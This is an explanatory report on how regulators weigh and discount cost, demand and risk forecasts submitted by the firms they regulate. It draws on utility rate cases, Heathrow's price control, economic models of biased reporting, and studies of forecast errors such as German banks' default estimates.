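# How regulators discount forecasts submitted by the party being regulated

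## Why regulators rely on forecasts from the firms they regulate

Some public authorities limit the prices of firms that face little competition, such as electricity networks, gas pipelines and large airports. Others decide whether a firm may do something dangerous, such as run a nuclear reactor. These decisions depend on predictions of costs, demand or risk, and the first prediction usually comes from the firm that stands to gain or lose. A prediction from that firm is called a submitted forecast. The firm has a reason to shade the forecast, which means moving it in the firm's favour, either by using false figures or by choosing favourable assumptions from among defensible ones. Authorities respond by discounting the forecast, which means they give it less weight, cut it by some amount or reject it outright.

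### Where a forecast enters the decision

According to *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025), three quarters of US customers buy their electricity and gas from investor-owned companies. State commissions set those companies' prices in rate cases, which run much like trials. In Michigan, the utility files an application with testimony and exhibits, opponents cross-examine its witnesses, an administrative law judge proposes a decision, and the commissioners must rule within ten months of the filing (Michigan Public Service Commission, *Rate Case Issue Brief*, 2018).

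*Revenue Requirement 101* (2022), by NASUCA, the US association of state consumer advocates, describes rate-setting in three steps. The commission first calculates the revenue requirement, the yearly sum that covers running costs, depreciation and a return on capital. It then divides that sum among classes of customer, such as homes and factories. Finally, it designs rates to collect each class's share. The utility may try to earn the return, but the Kansas Corporation Commission stresses in *How Rates Are Set* that it is not guaranteed.

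Forecasts enter at the first step, through the test year, a twelve-month period whose costs and sales represent all the years in which the new prices will apply. A historical test year uses actual figures, and the commission allows only changes that are "known and measurable", meaning that they are nearly certain to happen and the utility can document their size. A projected test year uses the utility's own forecast of a future year.

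Using a historical year still involves prediction, because it assumes that costs and sales will stay in the same balance. A report in the files of the Missouri Public Service Commission argues that this assumption fails when the cost of each unit sold is rising. The report also finds that utilities with projected test years earn higher returns and have better credit ratings, and it offers this as a reason to switch. But the same finding could also mean that projections give utilities more room to shade their forecasts.

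In 2011, 31 states used only historical test years to set utility rates, 4 used only forecasts and 15 let the utility choose, according to *Forecasting and Energy Demand Analysis* by the energy economist Dismukes (2011). Some states have since changed their rules. Missouri has let gas, water and sewer companies request a future test year since July 2026, though they must later refund customers if they spend less than they projected (statute reproduced by Counsel Stack). In Arizona, two electric utilities have asked to stop using historical test years and to adjust their rates every year based on more recent costs (Arizona Capitol Times 2026).

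A price control limits prices or revenue for several years ahead, so it needs a longer forecast than a test year does. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority explains in *Economic regulation of Heathrow Airport* (2022) that it sets one for Heathrow because the airport's market power could otherwise lead to higher prices and poorer service. The regulator adds up forecasts of the airport's running costs, depreciation and return on past investment, subtracts forecast income from sources such as shops and car parks, and divides the result by the forecast number of passengers. For the control that covers 2027 to 2031, the airport submitted its business plan in July 2025, more than five years before the last year it had to predict. The regulator plans to make its final decision in April 2027, as Job and Bora reported in *UK aviation watchdog proposes Heathrow airport charge cap for 2027-2031*.

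In a licence decision, by contrast, the authority grants or refuses permission, often with conditions. An applicant for a reactor licence estimates how likely a severe accident is, and a drug company predicts from its trials what a medicine will do to patients outside them. The authority uses the forecast to compare the expected harm with what the law tolerates. Fremeth and Holburn (2009), in *Information Asymmetries and Regulatory Rate-Making*, liken the approval of a new drug to the approval of new utility rates, because in each case the firm provides the evidence and an agency that knows the industry well has a better chance of finding the bias in it.

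### Why the firm writes the first draft

The simplest reason is that the firm has the data. It knows the condition of its equipment, the terms of its contracts and its managers' plans, while the regulator has to ask for this information. Economists call this an information asymmetry, and its size varies by item. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis point out that a regulator can check spending on fuel or wages fairly easily, but that the right amount of capital and the right return on it are much harder to judge.

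In their data, the gap between what utilities request and what commissions approve is wider when the request is harder to check. The cost of a utility's existing debt is on record, and the rates that utilities request for debt are very close to the rates that commissions approve. Analysts have to estimate the cost of equity, the return that shareholders require, with financial models, and requests and approvals for equity are much further apart. Part of this gap exists because the cost of equity is hard to estimate, even for parties that don't profit from a higher figure. In the two Arizona cases, the commission's staff and the state's consumer office argued for a return near 9% and the attorney general proposed 6%, and none of them had a profit at stake.

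A second reason is that a utility seeking higher prices usually bears the legal burden of proof, so it loses on any item it fails to support. In Michigan, it must show that each amount is needed, reasonable and prudent, and the commission excludes whatever falls short. Missouri's statute also puts the burden on the company seeking the increase. Rules like these all but oblige the firm to submit its case first and at length. Fremeth and Holburn report that when Commonwealth Edison, the largest electric utility in Illinois, asked for another $345 million a year in 2005, its initial filing contained more than 600 pages of evidence on over 100 cost issues. The commission took almost a year to decide and granted part of the request.

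Utilities usually get only part of the rate increase they request. Michigan utilities asked for increases of $1.53 billion between 2013 and 2017, and the commission approved $857 million, about 56%. The remaining 44% is not a measure of shading, because the total includes settlements and a utility that expects a cut has good reason to ask for more.

When prices are too high, the regulator must build the case for a cut, often with a fixed budget and poorer information, because a utility whose costs have fallen does not want to announce it. Fremeth and Holburn count roughly 950 increases and about 220 decreases in US electric rates between 1980 and 2000. Their statistical study of the same period, *Information Asymmetries and Regulatory Decision Costs* (2012), found that regulators with more information about a utility, including more experience in office, were more likely to cut rates and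 less likely to raise them. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis add that utilities time their rate cases, waiting longer between them when the existing return favours the firm. The firm therefore has some control over both its figures and when the regulator examines them.

### How a forecast becomes money

Suppose that a regulator allows an airport £1,000m of revenue and expects 80m passengers. The maximum charge is then

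£1,000m ÷ 80m = £12.50 per passenger.

If 90m passengers come, the airport collects 90m × £12.50 = £1,125m, which is £125m more than the regulator intended. With a forecast of 90m, the charge would have been £11.11. Some of the £125m goes on security staff and cleaners for the extra ten million passengers, though those passengers also buy coffee and pay for parking. If only 70m come, the airport collects £875m and bears the shortfall. A low forecast therefore helps the airport in both good and bad years, because it raises the charge per passenger.

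The Civil Aviation Authority (2026) describes its passenger forecast as the "denominator" that turns required revenue into a charge. In the higher of the two cases in *Economic regulation of Heathrow Airport* (2026), costs over five years are £19,876m and other income is £6,675m. That leaves £13,201m to collect from 428.5m passengers, or £30.81 each in 2024 prices. If the passenger forecast were 1% lower and nothing else changed, the charge would rise by about 31p. If 428.5m passengers still came, the airport would collect roughly £133m extra. Heathrow would not keep all of it, because its price control shares some of the gains and losses from traffic with the airlines. But a 1% difference is well within the range over which competent forecasters disagree.

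### Which way a firm would shade

The profitable direction depends on what the authority does with the number.

| Submitted forecast | Direction that benefits the firm | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | Up | Allowed revenue rises with expected costs, and the firm may keep some of what it does not spend |
| Other income, such as shops and parking | Down | The regulator subtracts it before setting the charge |
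| Demand, where price is revenue divided by volume | Down | A smaller divisor gives a higher price |
| Demand, where new plant earns a return | Up | Higher demand justifies more plant |
| Accident risk in a licence application | Down | Approval becomes more likely and safety conditions cheaper |

The same utility can gain from a low sales forecast in its rate case and a high demand forecast in the plan that justifies its next power station, for example a plan to serve new data centres. Clarkson (2016), in *Public Utility Regulation 201*, an article on a free-market energy blog, assumes that a utility will "low ball" its projected revenue in a future test year. This is an advocate's claim about motive, but the arithmetic above shows why a utility would have that motive.

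Customers who take part in the case have the opposite interest. In a workshop for regulators, Dismukes half-jokingly defined utility forecasting as the art of explaining why your predictions are better than the other side's. In Heathrow's previous review, the airport and the airlines took "diametrically opposed positions". The Civil Aviation Authority called these positions consistent with their commercial interests in *Economic regulation of Heathrow Airport* (2023). In the current review, the airport's figure for five years of running costs is £564m above the regulator's, and the airlines' figure is £808m below the regulator's.

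A US utility can profit from a high demand forecast because it helps justify building new plant. The utility earns its return as a percentage of its rate base, which is the value of the plant it owns after depreciation. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis give the example of a $10 billion rate base and an allowed return of 8%, which lets the utility collect $800 million a year for its lenders and shareholders. If these investors would have supplied the money for 6%, $200 million of that is surplus, and each further $1 billion of plant adds another $20 million a year. If the commission allowed exactly 6%, new plant would earn investors no more than they could get elsewhere. The utility therefore has an incentive to build when its allowed return exceeds its cost of capital, which economists call the Averch–Johnson effect, after a 1962 paper.

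Evidence that utilities act on the incentive was weak for a long time, as Dunkle Werner and Jarvis acknowledge. In their working paper, which uses four decades of US rate cases, they find that a rise of one percentage point in the gap between the allowed return on equity and its estimated cost is associated with 3–4% more capital. They estimate that excess returns cost consumers about $7 billion a year, the great majority of it from the higher return itself rather than the additional plant. They also note that other pressures, such as barriers to permits, can leave utilities with too little plant. Regulators therefore have reason to examine a utility's demand forecast closely, but not to assume that any particular forecast is too high.

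### Shading, optimism and honest error

The planners of the airport that forecast 80m passengers and received 90m may have expected 88m and written down 80m, which is deliberate shading. Or they may have believed in 80m and been wrong by chance, because fuel became cheap or a rival airport closed for repairs. That is honest error, and over many forecasts it should produce both overestimates and underestimates. Optimism lies between the two, because an optimistic forecaster believes the number but has unintentionally skewed it towards the outcome they hope for.

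Optimism can work against a firm's interests. Managers who sincerely overrate their airport's appeal will predict too many passengers and end up with a lower charge, and managers who overrate their own efficiency will predict low costs and receive a smaller allowance. But optimism and self-interest bias a forecast in the same direction when a utility forecasts demand for a plant it wants to build, or when engineers estimate the accident risk of a reactor they designed. A low risk estimate in a licence application could therefore result from either sincere confidence or deliberate calculation.

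A regulator cannot tell from one forecast which of these it is looking at. When it makes its decision, it does not know the outcome, so it cannot measure the error. Later it can measure the total error, but not how much each of the three possible components contributed. A miss in the profitable direction proves little by itself, since neutral forecasters miss too. In June 2022 the Civil Aviation Authority, which earns nothing from a low figure, assumed 54.9 million passengers at Heathrow for that year, and 61.6 million came.

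An audit usually won't help either. Fremeth and Holburn describe how Duke Energy under-reported its regulated income by $124 million between 1998 and 2000, which the South Carolina commission failed to notice for almost three years. An analyst in Duke's accounting department finally reported it, and an independent audit confirmed it. Those figures covered past income, so an auditor could check them against ledgers. But a firm that chooses the most pessimistic of four reasonable growth rates has falsified nothing, and its files may contain no other number for an auditor to find.

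AI developers now also submit forecasts of what their models will be able to do and how much risk they will pose, including under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

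## How much weight a biased forecast deserves

A regulator can still learn something from a forecast it suspects the firm has shaded. It usually has its own estimate, from past costs or from its staff, and can move that estimate part of the way towards the firm's figure. How far it should move depends more on how well it can predict the firm's bias than on how large that bias is.

### Combining two estimates

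Suppose that a regulator expects a project to cost £100m, and that its error has variance V0. Variance is the average squared error, and its square root, the standard deviation, is roughly the size of a typical error. The firm then submits a forecast with three components:

report = truth + bias + noise

Noise is honest error that averages zero. Bias covers both shading and optimism. The regulator does not know the bias in this report, but it has an estimate and some idea of how far off that estimate could be.

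The regulator first subtracts the expected bias. This leaves a second estimate of the cost that is right on average, with an error variance equal to the variance of the bias plus the variance of the noise. It then averages the two estimates, with weight w on the corrected report and 1 − w on its own figure. If the errors are independent, the error variance of the average is

(1 − w)² × V0 + w² × (variance of bias + variance of noise),

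which is smallest when

w = V0 ÷ (V0 + variance of bias + variance of noise).

Suppose the regulator's own estimate is £100m, with a standard deviation of £10m, so V0 is 100. The firm reports £130m. The regulator expects a bias of £10m, with a standard deviation of £10m, and noise with a standard deviation of £5m. The weight is 100 ÷ (100 + 100 + 25) = 0.44. Subtracting the expected bias gives a corrected report of £120m, so the revised estimate is £100m + 0.44 × £20m, or about £109m. The firm's figure was £30m above the regulator's but raised the regulator's estimate by only £9m. Even with this much doubt about the bias, using the forecast reduces the typical error from £10m to £7.5m.

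In the following table, every report comes to £120m after the regulator subtracts the expected bias. Only uncertainty about the bias changes the result.

| What the regulator knows about the bias | Report | Weight | Revised estimate | Typical remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is zero | £120m | 0.80 | £116m | £4.5m |
| It is exactly £30m | £150m | 0.80 | £116m | £4.5m |
| It averages £10m, with a standard deviation of £10m | £130m | 0.44 | £109m | £7.5m |
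| It averages £10m, with a standard deviation of £20m | £130m | 0.19 | £104m | £9.0m |

A regulator can correct for a known bias of any size without losing information. The firm that always adds £30m is therefore as useful to the regulator as the honest firm, because the regulator can subtract the £30m. An uncertain bias does make a forecast less informative. If a firm's bias averages zero but varies by £10m either way, its forecast deserves a weight of only 0.44.

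The weight also depends on how much the regulator already knows. If its own estimate had a standard deviation of £20m instead of £10m, the weight in the worked example would rise from 0.44 to 0.76. A poorly informed regulator should therefore give more weight to the firm's forecast, but it is also the least able to judge how biased that forecast is.

Two of the assumptions often fail in practice. Regulators commonly build their own estimates from data that the firm supplied, so the two errors are not independent, and agreement between the figures is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. The regulator must also estimate the average bias and its variance, which it can sometimes do from the firm's track record. Without a track record, it has to assume a wide range of possible biases and so give the forecast less weight.

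### When the firm expects the discount

A firm that knows how the regulator will discount its forecast can adjust the forecast in advance to offset the discount. The calculation so far leaves this out because it treats bias as fixed. If the regulator always multiplies forecasts by k, the firm divides its forecast by k before submitting it. With k at 0.8, a firm that needs £100m asks for £125m and receives £100m.

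A flat cut hurts only firms that do not expect it or are too scrupulous to inflate their requests. Michigan's utilities received 56% of what they requested overall between 2013 and 2017. If they could count on that share, a utility that needed $100m would request about $179m, and the commission's approval rate would look as strict as before.

This arithmetic doesn't stop the firm from asking for more than it needs, so something else must limit the padding. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, lists several deterrents to misreporting. An audit may uncover it and lead to a penalty, managers have to spend time "cooking the numbers", and experiments suggest that many people dislike lying.

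Suppose that the cost to the firm is (c ÷ 2) times the square of the padding, so that large exaggerations cost disproportionately more than small ones. Let g be what the firm gains from each £1m that it adds to the regulator's estimate. Padding of p raises that estimate by w × p, so the firm's net gain is

g × w × p − (c ÷ 2) × p².

One more unit of padding brings in g × w and costs c × p. The firm stops where the two are equal:

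padding = g × w ÷ c.

The weight appears in the numerator, so padding increases with the weight the regulator gives the report. With g at 22.5 and c at 1, a weight of 0.8 leads to £18m of padding, and a weight of 0.44 leads to £10m. If the regulator ignores the report, there is no padding, but the regulator also gets no information from it.

If the regulator knows both g and c, it can work out the padding and subtract it. *Module 4*, Jiang's (2025) Duke University lecture slides on how managers report to investors, derives this result for a manager who wants a high share price. Investors subtract exactly what the manager added and recover the company's true value. The manager gains nothing from the exaggeration but still bears its cost. The manager can't stop exaggerating, because investors would keep subtracting and undervalue the company. A utility that everyone expects to pad its forecasts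 is in the same position.

Jiang remarks that this tidy outcome does not seem to fit the empirical findings. One way to explain the misfit is that outsiders are unsure what the manager wants. Fischer and Verrecchia built a model around this uncertainty in 2000, and Nguyen (2015), in *Reporting Bias*, sets out its solution. Only the manager knows how much a higher share price is worth to them, and some managers want a lower one. Investors can subtract the average padding but not the padding in the report in front of them. For a regulator, the weight becomes

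w = V0 ÷ (V0 + variance of noise + (w ÷ c)² × variance of g).

The weight appears on both sides of Fischer and Verrecchia's equation because it determines how much firms pad their forecasts, and the variation in that padding determines the weight. The equation has one solution. If g has a mean and standard deviation of 22.5, and c is 1, the weight is 0.44, as in the worked example, and padding has a mean and standard deviation of £10m. If the cost of exaggeration doubles, the weight rises to 0.59 and average padding falls to about £6.6m. Stiffer penalties for misreporting therefore reduce exaggeration and make the forecast more useful.

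If the regulator knew that g was 22.5, average padding would be higher, at £18m, because the regulator would trust the corrected report more. But the regulator's typical error would be only £4.5m, compared with £7.5m when the motive is uncertain. A regulator that judged its success by how little firms exaggerate would wrongly conclude that it did better when the motive was uncertain.

A regulator can therefore make a forecast more informative by finding out what the firm stands to gain from it. Jiang cites a 2018 study by Ferri and colleagues that tested this idea on the stock market, using 2006 US rules that made companies disclose how they pay their executives. Share prices responded more strongly to earnings reports when investors knew more about managers' incentives. Regulators set prices very differently from stock markets, but the same reasoning suggests they would benefit from knowing,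 for example, whether a utility's managers earn bonuses for spending less than the allowance.

Some firms would be better off if they could not bias their forecasts. According to Nguyen, a manager benefits on average from being able to bias reports only if the manager's motive is hard enough to predict, which in this report's notation means that the standard deviation of g exceeds its average. If everybody knows that a firm wants a high figure, padding the forecast brings the firm no benefit and leaves it worse off, so it has a reason to accept audits that would make padding impossible.

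A regulator might also try to find the right weight by trial and error. Suppose it starts at 0.8 in the example with uncertain motives. Padding then varies so much between firms that 0.22 would have been the better weight. Once the regulator uses 0.22, firms pad so little that 0.67 looks better. The weight settles at 0.44 only after many such swings.

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that a decision-maker can do better than this resting point by committing in advance to a lower weight. At 0.44 the regulator is already making the best use of the reports it receives, so a slightly lower weight, taken alone, reduces accuracy very little. But it also makes firms pad less, which improves the reports. In the example, the best weight to commit to is about 0.37, which reduces average padding from £10m to £8.4m and the variance of the regulator's error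 by about 5%.

That is a small gain, and the promise is hard to keep. Once the firms have filed their less padded reports, the best weight to give them would be about 0.51, and a commission that has to justify its decision on the evidence will be under pressure to use it. Frankel and Kartik also stress that their result assumes that manipulation destroys information. If the regulator knows the motive exactly and can undo the padding, it gains no accuracy from committing to a lower weight.

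### Claims the regulator cannot check

People can exaggerate some statements without penalty because nobody can check them, such as a utility's assurance that its engineers have confidence in a contractor. Economists call such statements cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a listener can learn from them when the speaker and listener want somewhat different decisions.

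In the standard example, the true value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The regulator wants its decision to equal the true value, and the firm wants the decision to exceed it by a bias b, here 0.1. If the regulator believed exact figures, a firm with a true value of 0.5 would claim 0.6, so exact figures cannot be credible. The firm may still be able to say credibly whether the value is low or high.

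Let x be the cut-off between the two. When the regulator hears "low", it chooses the middle of the lower range, x ÷ 2. When it hears "high", it chooses the middle of the upper range, (1 + x) ÷ 2. A firm exactly at the cut-off must find the two decisions equally good, so its ideal decision, x + b, has to lie halfway between them:

x + b = x ÷ 2 + 1/4, which gives x = 1/2 − 2b.

With b at 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3, and the regulator chooses either 0.15 or 0.65. A firm at 0.3 would like the regulator to choose 0.4, which is equally far from both. Firms below the cut-off prefer to say "low" and firms above it prefer to say "high", so no firm has a reason to lie. A third message would not work, because each range has to be 4b, or 0.4, wider than the one below it. The second and third ranges would then need a combined width of more than 1.2, and the whole scale is 1 wide.

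Even this crude exchange reduces the regulator's typical error from 0.29 to 0.18. The regulator also learns more from a statement that goes against the firm's interest than from one that serves it, because "low" narrows the value to a range of 0.3, while "high" narrows it only to a range of 0.7.

The firm can convey finer distinctions when its conflict of interest with the regulator is smaller. At a bias of 0.01 it can use seven distinct messages, and at 0.25 or more its claims carry no information. The general result, that the firm can reveal only which range the truth lies in, has held up, although Kono and Kandori (2021) had to repair part of the original proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*. This result describes the best case for the regulator. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4*, from an MIT course, that there is always another equilibrium in which the firm's messages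 are meaningless and the regulator ignores them.

The example assumes a firm that wants the regulator's estimate to be only slightly above the true figure. This may be true of an applicant for a reactor licence, since a severe accident would destroy its own plant too. If a utility wants a higher allowance whatever its real costs, the assumption fails and its unsupported claims about those costs deserve no weight.

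Such a utility may still be believable on other questions. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller wants a sale but does not mind which good it sells, so it can credibly say which is better. This raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. By the same logic, a utility that always wants more money could truthfully say which of two projects is more urgent, if it earns the same from both. Wolitzky doubts how robust this is, because even a slight preference for one of the goods could determine what the seller says.

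Economists have also asked whether the decision-maker should let the informed party decide instead of interpreting its claims. For a regulator, that would mean approving the forecast as filed. Kartik reports Dessein's result that, in the uniform example, letting the informed party decide is better whenever cheap talk can convey anything. At a bias of 0.1, the firm would always choose 0.1 too much, for an average squared error of 0.010, compared with 0.031 if the regulator acts on claims of "low" or "high". But a firm that wants as much as it can get would choose the maximum, so the result offers little support for approving rate requests as filed.

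Kartik then adds a penalty for lying to the same example, equal to some multiple of the square of the exaggeration. If that multiple is 1, the firm minds misstating its value by a given amount as much as missing its preferred decision by that amount. The regulator can then work out a firm's true value exactly if it is at most about 0.86. Firms in this range still exaggerate, so that a firm at 0.5 claims 0.6, but the regulator knows this and corrects for it. The average squared error drops to about 0.0002, compared with 0.010 from letting the firm decide.

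The method fails above 0.86 because every firm there claims the maximum of 1. Each firm has to exaggerate to distinguish itself from those below it, and firms near the top have no room left to exaggerate. The same problem affects any forecast with an upper limit, such as a probability, which cannot exceed 100%. When a firm claims the maximum, the regulator can infer only that the true value is near it.

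### Evidence the regulator can check

Grossman and Milgrom, in separate papers in 1981, studied the opposite case, in which the firm can withhold evidence but cannot falsify it. Suppose an independent survey of a gas company's pipes supports spending of £100m, £110m, £120m or £130m, each equally likely. The company wants a high allowance and can either show the survey or withhold it.

If every company kept quiet, the regulator would assume the average, £115m. But a company whose survey supports £120m or £130m would then gain by showing it. The regulator would infer that any company still silent had a survey supporting £100m or £110m, an average of £105m, so the company with £110m would show its survey as well. Only the company with £100m has nothing to gain by showing its survey, so the regulator can assume £100m when a company is silent. Economists call this unravelling. The regulator ends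 up with all the information even though no rule compels companies to disclose it.

The same reasoning applies to vague answers. In Kartik's version of the model, when a party claims only that the value lies in a range, the decision-maker assumes the least favourable value for that party. If the gas company says its survey supports "between £110m and £130m", the regulator should assume £110m, because a company with a higher result would have reported it.

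Unravelling depends on the company having the evidence and on the regulator knowing that it does. Suppose there is an even chance that nobody ever carried out the survey. Some silent companies then have nothing to show, so the regulator cannot fairly assume the worst about all of them, and its best estimate for a silent company is about £112m. Companies whose surveys support £100m or £110m now stay silent too, because the regulator cannot tell them apart from companies without a survey. A company whose survey supports £100m gains almost £12m this way. If the regulator can find out whether a survey exists, it can again assume the worst about a company that has one and stays silent, even if it never sees the contents.

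A firm may also stay silent because disclosure is expensive, even when the evidence would help its case. It will leave out anything that would improve its case by less than the cost of preparing the evidence and defending it under cross-examination. *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs* finds that when reporting is costly, the parties affected by a decision typically never reveal everything to the decision-maker. Competition between the parties usually limits manipulation, so there is reason to hear both an airport and its airlines. But with reporting costs, the decision-maker can sometimes get a better outcome by barring one side from reporting.

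The regulator must also know whether the firm gains from a forecast that is too high or too low. A utility may want a low demand forecast in its rate case, to support higher rates, but a high one to justify a new power station. If it withholds a demand study that bears on both, the regulator cannot tell which result the utility would want to hide.

A regulator can check a contract or a pipe survey, but it cannot check a forecast against a year that has not happened yet. It can verify the material behind the forecast, but the firm may submit only the most favourable of several demand studies. If the regulator knows the other studies exist, it can assume that they suited the firm less. Otherwise, it will treat the one study as all the evidence and give it too much weight.

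## Measuring bias from past forecasts

A regulator can estimate a firm's average bias, and how much its errors vary around that average, by comparing the firm's past forecasts with what happened. The estimates depend heavily on which forecasts and outcomes the regulator compares.

### From past errors to a correction

Firms revise their forecasts, and the last revision before the event is usually close to the truth. The record should therefore use the version that the regulator relied on when it made its decision. The regulator also has to define the outcome so that it covers the same thing as the forecast. If a utility's demand forecast leaves out the savings from its efficiency programmes, it will look too high next to the meter readings even if everything else in it was right. Because errors tend to be larger for forecasts made further ahead, a forecast made three years ahead should be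 grouped with other three-year forecasts.

Part of each error comes from events that affect every firm's forecast, such as a recession or a jump in steel prices. The regulator can estimate this shared part from the average error of similar firms over the same period, and subtract it.

Suppose that a network company has submitted five forecasts of its costs, each three years ahead.

| Forecast | Outcome | Error | Average error of similar firms | Difference |
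|---|---|---|---|---|
| £108m | £100m | +8% | +2% | +6 points |
| £126m | £120m | +5% | −1% | +6 points |
| £150m | £125m | +20% | +12% | +8 points |
| £153m | £150m | +2% | −3% | +5 points |
| £176m | £160m | +10% | 0% | +10 points |

The differences average 7 points. Their squared distances from 7 are 1, 1, 1, 4 and 9, which add up to 16. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of forecasts, gives a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 points. Without the subtraction, the average error would be 9% and the standard deviation nearly 7 points, mostly because of one bad year for the whole industry.

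If the company now forecasts £214m, the regulator can divide by 1.07 and get £200m. But the 7% is a rough estimate because it comes from only five forecasts. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.5% to 9.5%, so the regulator can be fairly sure that the company forecasts too high but much less sure by how much.

The weighting formula needs only the combined variance of bias and noise, which a regulator can calculate directly from past errors. But 2 points understates the likely error in the next forecast, because that forecast will also be exposed to an industry-wide shock that can't be subtracted in advance.

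Subtracting the industry's average error from a company's own error can also hide deliberate bias. If every company pads its cost forecasts for the same reason, the average includes that padding, and subtracting it removes the shared padding from each company's measured bias. The error of a forecaster with no stake in the decision is a better benchmark, where such a forecaster exists.

### Errors that a whole industry shares

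*Load Forecasting in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning* (Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 2016) compares the demand forecasts that 12 western US utilities made between 2003 and 2007 with actual demand up to 2014. Some utilities had already subtracted expected efficiency savings from their forecasts, so the researchers did the same for the others to make the forecasts comparable.

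Eleven of the 12 utilities overestimated the growth in electricity consumption. They had expected growth between 0.6% and 2.6% a year, but on average consumption barely changed. Across all 12, forecast growth rates were too high by an average of 1.6 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Over the whole period, Portland General Electric forecast 19% more consumption than occurred, while NorthWestern Energy forecast 2% less. Forecasts of peak demand growth were too high in eight of the 11 cases with data.

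Overestimating demand benefits a utility seeking to earn a return on new plant, but the 2008 recession would also have pushed an honest forecast too high. A later article from the same project, *Long term load forecasting accuracy in electric utility integrated resource planning* (Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues, 2018), names overestimated economic growth as a key reason for the errors. About three quarters of the utilities took their economic and population forecasts from outside sources, such as universities, government agencies and consultants. Economists with no financial stake in new power stations also failed to foresee how slow the recovery would be.

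The recession is a weaker excuse for the errors in later plans. Avista, a utility based in Washington state, forecast growth of 2.35% a year to 2014 in its 2005 plan, but consumption fell slightly. In 2011, well after the downturn began, it still forecast growth of 1.62% a year, but consumption fell by 1.11% a year. Portland General Electric raised its growth forecasts over time from 1.78% to 2.30% a year, while its sales stayed roughly flat. But these later forecasts cover only two or three years, so one unusual year can distort the measured error far more than it would for an eight-year forecast.

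Customers can also bias a forecast without the utility intending it. Some utilities reported that industrial customers commonly announce plans to arrive or expand but rarely warn that they are about to close. A utility that believed every announcement would forecast too much demand. The utilities with larger errors did tend to sell more of their electricity to industry.

Utilities without shareholders offer a rough test of whether the profit motive inflates forecasts. Two of the 12 utilities, in Los Angeles and Seattle, belong to their cities. They overestimated growth by 0.6 and 0.9 percentage points a year, compared with an average of 1.8 points for the ten investor-owned companies. The gap is consistent with a profit motive, but two utilities are too few to establish one, and the two cities may have had steadier economies. As a group, the 12 later added about as much generating capacity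 as they had planned, partly to replace plants that closed. Carvallo and colleagues suggest that something other than growth in demand may have driven those purchases.

### Bias without a profit motive

Government agencies must also forecast what it will cost firms to comply with the rules they propose. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared such forecasts with later studies of the actual costs for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. The estimate of total cost was too high for 12 rules and too low for six.

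The agencies made these estimates themselves. The study considered industry's figures only as a possible influence on them, so its count of 12 to six can't show how much industry exaggerates. The agencies' motives don't easily explain the errors either, because an agency that wanted strict rules would have reason to understate their cost, and these errors overstated it.

The study finds more ordinary causes. Firms invented cheaper ways to comply, and some rules cut emissions by less than the agencies had predicted, so both their costs and their benefits were lower than forecast. Some laws encouraged agencies to estimate the highest likely cost instead of the average. Agencies also changed some rules after estimating their cost, so the forecast and actual costs were for different rules.

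Whether past forecasts appear biased depends on which outcome the researcher measures. For rules from the two main US agencies in the sample, which regulate the environment and workplace safety, estimates of the cost per unit of pollution or risk removed were too high about as often as too low. An agency can be right on average about the cost of removing a ton of pollution and still overestimate the total cost if firms remove fewer tons than it predicted.

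The best-known example of industry's own estimates comes from the US programme to cut sulphur dioxide from power stations. Early industry estimates went as high as $1,500 a ton, but by the time of the study firms could buy a permit to emit a ton for about $150. This comparison uses the highest of several estimates and covers only one programme. A fair record would also include the lower estimates and the programmes that cost more than industry expected.

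Agencies have had little reason to compile such records. Harrington and colleagues note that the law generally doesn't require agencies to check their estimates afterwards, and that the results may embarrass them. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined studies of 13 major US environmental rules and found that most of the studies looked at how firms had complied, while only some covered elements of the cost per unit.

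Forecasters who want a project approved often underestimate its costs. Harrington and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Pickrell of rail projects in eight US cities, where local officials seeking federal money "grossly" overestimated passenger numbers and underestimated costs. Pickrell blamed the federal grant process, which favoured expensive projects over buses.

But honest forecasts can also produce a record of underestimated costs. Suppose two designs for a station would each cost £100m, and an honest engineer's estimate for each is equally likely to be £90m or £110m. The authority picks the design with the lower estimate. At least one estimate is £90m three times out of four, so the chosen design's estimate averages £95m, but the station always costs £100m. An unbiased engineer therefore appears to underestimate costs. Economists call this the winner's curse. Including the rejected designs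 would balance the record, but nobody finds out what they would have cost.

### When the same forecast has different consequences

A cleaner test of motive compares two forecasts of the same event, only one of which affects the forecaster's costs. A German banking reform made such a comparison possible. Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. From 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate each borrower's probability of default, the chance that the borrower fails to repay within a year. A lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital.

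Supervisors approved these models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates determined its capital requirement for some loans but not others. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used the German central bank's credit register to study 45 such banks between 2008 and 2012. It compared the default probabilities that different banks reported for the same company in the same year. Estimates that affected capital were 22–29% lower. A surprise in the economy can't explain that difference, because the banks were predicting the same company's default.

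Actual defaults also suggest that banks underestimated risk when their estimates determined how much capital they had to hold. For these loans, banks reported an average default probability of 1.8%, but between 2.1% and 3.0% defaulted each year. For the other loans, the average estimate was 2.6%, and between 1.9% and 2.6% defaulted. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the first group by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

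The banks also seem to have known which loans were risky. They charged an average of 8.8% interest on the loans whose estimates counted and 7.9% on the others, according to rates the researchers worked out from repayments and company accounts. The underestimates were greater where a bank had more to gain, for example when it was short of capital.

When an existing loan came under the new system, its reported probability didn't change significantly. The problem was worse for loans made after the reform. Behn and colleagues say that their paper is not about outright fraud. They prefer the explanation that banks used the discretion the rules gave them in their own favour, which is the kind of shading an audit is least likely to catch.

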